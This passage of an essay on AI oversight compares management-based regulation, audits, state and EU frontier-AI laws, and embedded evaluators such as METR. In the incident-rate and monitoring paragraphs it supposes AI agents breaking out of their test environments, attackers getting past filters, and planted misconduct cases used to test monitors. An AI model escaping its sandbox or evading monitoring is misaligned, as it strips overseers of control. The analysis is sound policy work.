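Krawiec and Laufer wrote mainly about programmes that reduce a company's liability. Researchers have found better results from management-based regulation, in which a law makes companies plan how to reduce a harm that somebody measures. The government requires each company to study its own operations and set goals and procedures for reducing risk, but doesn't tell it which technology to use or how much harm to prevent.

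Coglianese and Nash (2006) describe a private version, the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. It requires managers to assess possible accidents, write an emergency plan, train employees and explain the risks to people nearby. Laws that make AI developers write safety frameworks take the same approach.

In the 1990s, 14 American states adopted management-based rules for toxic chemicals, under which planning was compulsory. In *Are management-based regulations effective?* (2007), the economist Lori Bennear compared changes in toxic releases at just over 31,000 manufacturing plants in states with and without the rules, to estimate how much of any fall might be due to them. She found that plants under the rules reduced their releases by more than other plants, and were more likely to change their production so that it created less waste to begin with. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory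 Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* examined state programmes and a 1990 federal law, and also found strong evidence that such measures can affect pollution.

This evidence is encouraging but limited. Plants report their own releases, and a pound of one chemical may do far more damage than a pound of another. The states that passed these laws may also have differed from other states in ways that are hard to control for.

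A larger obstacle to applying the result to AI is that nobody can measure the danger from a model the way a plant weighs its chemicals. Mine regulators could also measure danger, by counting deaths and injuries. In 1974, underground mining killed 0.75 of every thousand workers in the United States and 0.19 in Britain. One American coal company had 21 lost-workday injuries per 200,000 hours worked, while another had only 3. Regulators can use figures like these to tell when a company's rules are failing, even if the rules look good on paper.

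AI regulators could collect comparable data on incidents short of a catastrophe, but they would need to know how much work the models did as well as how many incidents occurred. If one developer's agents broke out of their test environments three times in a million hours of work, and another's six times in ten million hours, the second developer would have twice as many incidents but only a fifth of the rate. A low rate would still not prove that a catastrophe was unlikely, since the rarest failures may have different causes.

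### Checking procedures or checking risk

Feeley and Simon said penal agencies had come to judge themselves by their own procedures, and the accounting scholar Michael Power found the same in many other organisations. In *The Audit Society*, he argues that political demands for accountability led to more and more auditing, including in medicine, teaching and the environment. Organisations made their work easier to audit, and people came to expect more from audits than audits could deliver. An auditor who can't judge whether a school teaches well can still check that it has a system for reviewing lessons and that someone fills in the forms.

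Anthropic's annual outside review is an audit of this type, since it covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Anthropic could pass it by publishing a Risk Report on time and informing the board, even if the report greatly underestimated how easily an attacker could get past the filters.

The rest of the policy is less inward-looking. Risk Reports must also cover the remaining danger, and Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to investigate the case that its models are dangerous. Outside experts who review a report must assess its reasoning, state their disagreements and recommend ways to reduce the risk further. The Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the reviewers, who can't have a financial stake in Anthropic or close personal ties to its staff. Reviewers must keep trade secrets confidential but can otherwise publish their criticisms.

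The claim that a system comes to be judged by its own procedures is therefore only partly true of Anthropic. The company tries to judge itself by the risk it creates, unlike a parole office that counts urine tests. But it guarantees an outside check of its procedures every year and requires one of its conclusions only in certain circumstances. If money or time ran short, the check of conclusions would be easier to drop.

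A reviewer also can't simply judge outcomes instead of procedures, because the most important outcome is a catastrophe that everyone hopes will never happen. The drug company's weak samples suggest a compromise. A reviewer could plant 100 simulated cases of misconduct by an AI model in a developer's records and count how many the monitoring system caught. If it caught 70, its true success rate on such cases would probably be between about 60 and 78 percent. The planted cases might be easier to spot than real ones, so the result could overstate how well the system works. Even so, the test could expose poor monitoring at a company that had followed every procedure.

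### What the new laws require

Governments have begun to apply parts of Braithwaite's model to AI, but apparently not the part he relied on to keep companies from writing weak rules.

| | Who writes the rules | Who approves them | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braithwaite's model | The company, above a legal minimum | A government agency | An internal compliance group, which the agency audits |
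| California's SB 53 | The company | Nobody in advance | State officials, who receive incident reports and summaries of some risk assessments |
| New York's RAISE Act | The company | Nobody in advance | State officials, who receive incident reports |
| Illinois's SB 315 | The company | Nobody in advance | Independent auditors as well as the state |
| The EU's AI Act and code of practice | The company, usually following a code that independent experts drafted | The European Commission approved the code but doesn't have to approve each company's rules | The Commission, which can evaluate models itself |

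Since January 2026, SB 53 has required developers of the most capable models with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and follow it. Most serious incidents must be reported to the state within 15 days. New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and sets a 72-hour deadline, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, published in November 2026. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028. In Europe, signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still show that it meets the Act's requirements.

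California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, and New York can fine up to the same amount for a first violation. The European Commission can restrict a model's sale and fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, 3 percent is $1.5 billion. A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of revenue even for the smallest company that SB 53's framework requirement covers, so it would hardly influence a decision about a launch worth $500 million.

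Bad publicity might influence it more. Braithwaite describes the pesticide Kepone, which earned Allied Chemical $600,000 a year until the company's illegal dumping of it was discovered. Fines, legal fees, settlements and other payments then cost the company almost $30 million, or about 50 years of profit from the product. Allied's chief executive had not known what Kepone was.

In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) defend California's approach as a way to learn. Lawmakers who act too early may entrench bad policies, and those who wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 lets the companies design their own precautions, since they have most of the expertise, but it makes them disclose evidence that officials can check and use in later laws. Singer and colleagues regard it as a first step. They want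 California to build up its capacity to evaluate models, make sure the state hears enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. (One contributor has since joined Anthropic, one of the report's advisers has joined OpenAI, and another contributor now works for the California office that receives the incident reports.)

Their defence is reasonable but incomplete, because SB 53 punishes companies for breaking their own rules without letting anyone reject those rules as too vague. A company can break a promise to fix any serious flaw in its filters within seven days, but it will almost never break a promise to respond "appropriately". Braithwaite noticed the same problem in accounting law, which required "true and fair" accounts. Companies accused of breaking that law could always find a distinguished accountant to defend what they had done. He expected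 specific rules to make convictions easier, but his proposal, unlike SB 53, let the agency insist on them.

AI companies also have the two rulebooks that Braithwaite hoped to merge. According to its policy, Anthropic addresses laws such as SB 53 in separate documents, and OpenAI does the same. So a company might break a promise in its best-known safety policy without breaking the framework that California can enforce, although SB 53 also forbids seriously misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. Separate documents let companies experiment with a voluntary policy without legal danger. But a reader who sees that a company has a safety policy and that the law enforces safety frameworks could easily assume that they are the same document.

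### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have gone further than American law requires by letting outsiders work inside their companies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees access similar to its own staff's. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

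These evaluators can publish their findings, within limits. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to METR's reports but can't veto them, although it could have vetoed an earlier METR review. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish. OpenAI's evaluators work within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

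This is a substantial improvement on an annual check of procedures, because someone who sees daily work can notice problems that never reach a report. But the comparison with bank examiners is generous, because a bank examiner works for a government that can order the bank to change its behaviour, while METR's staff are there at Anthropic's invitation. If the invitation ended, METR would lose much of its ability to study the company, so even an evaluator with complete integrity might hesitate to make a criticism that could end it. METR also works inside both companies, which helps it compare them but means that its blind spots could affect what the public learns about each.

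Amodei wants the law to require embedded evaluators, and notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommended similar steps for the whole industry. A legal requirement would protect evaluators from losing access when they criticise a company. It would also raise a problem American drug regulators faced in the late 1970s, when they required every laboratory that tested drugs to have an internal quality unit. Drug companies objected that if officials could read the units' reports, staff would write them for public relations and stop being frank with management. The regulators agreed not to ask for the reports routinely.

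Braithwaite preferred to let a company keep such reports confidential only while it acted on them. Applied to AI, this rule would let a developer deal privately with a problem an evaluator had found. If the developer did not act, the evaluator would have to send the full finding to a regulator, including anything the developer had removed from the public version. Trade secrets would stay out of public view, but the developer could no longer use confidentiality to avoid fixing the problem.
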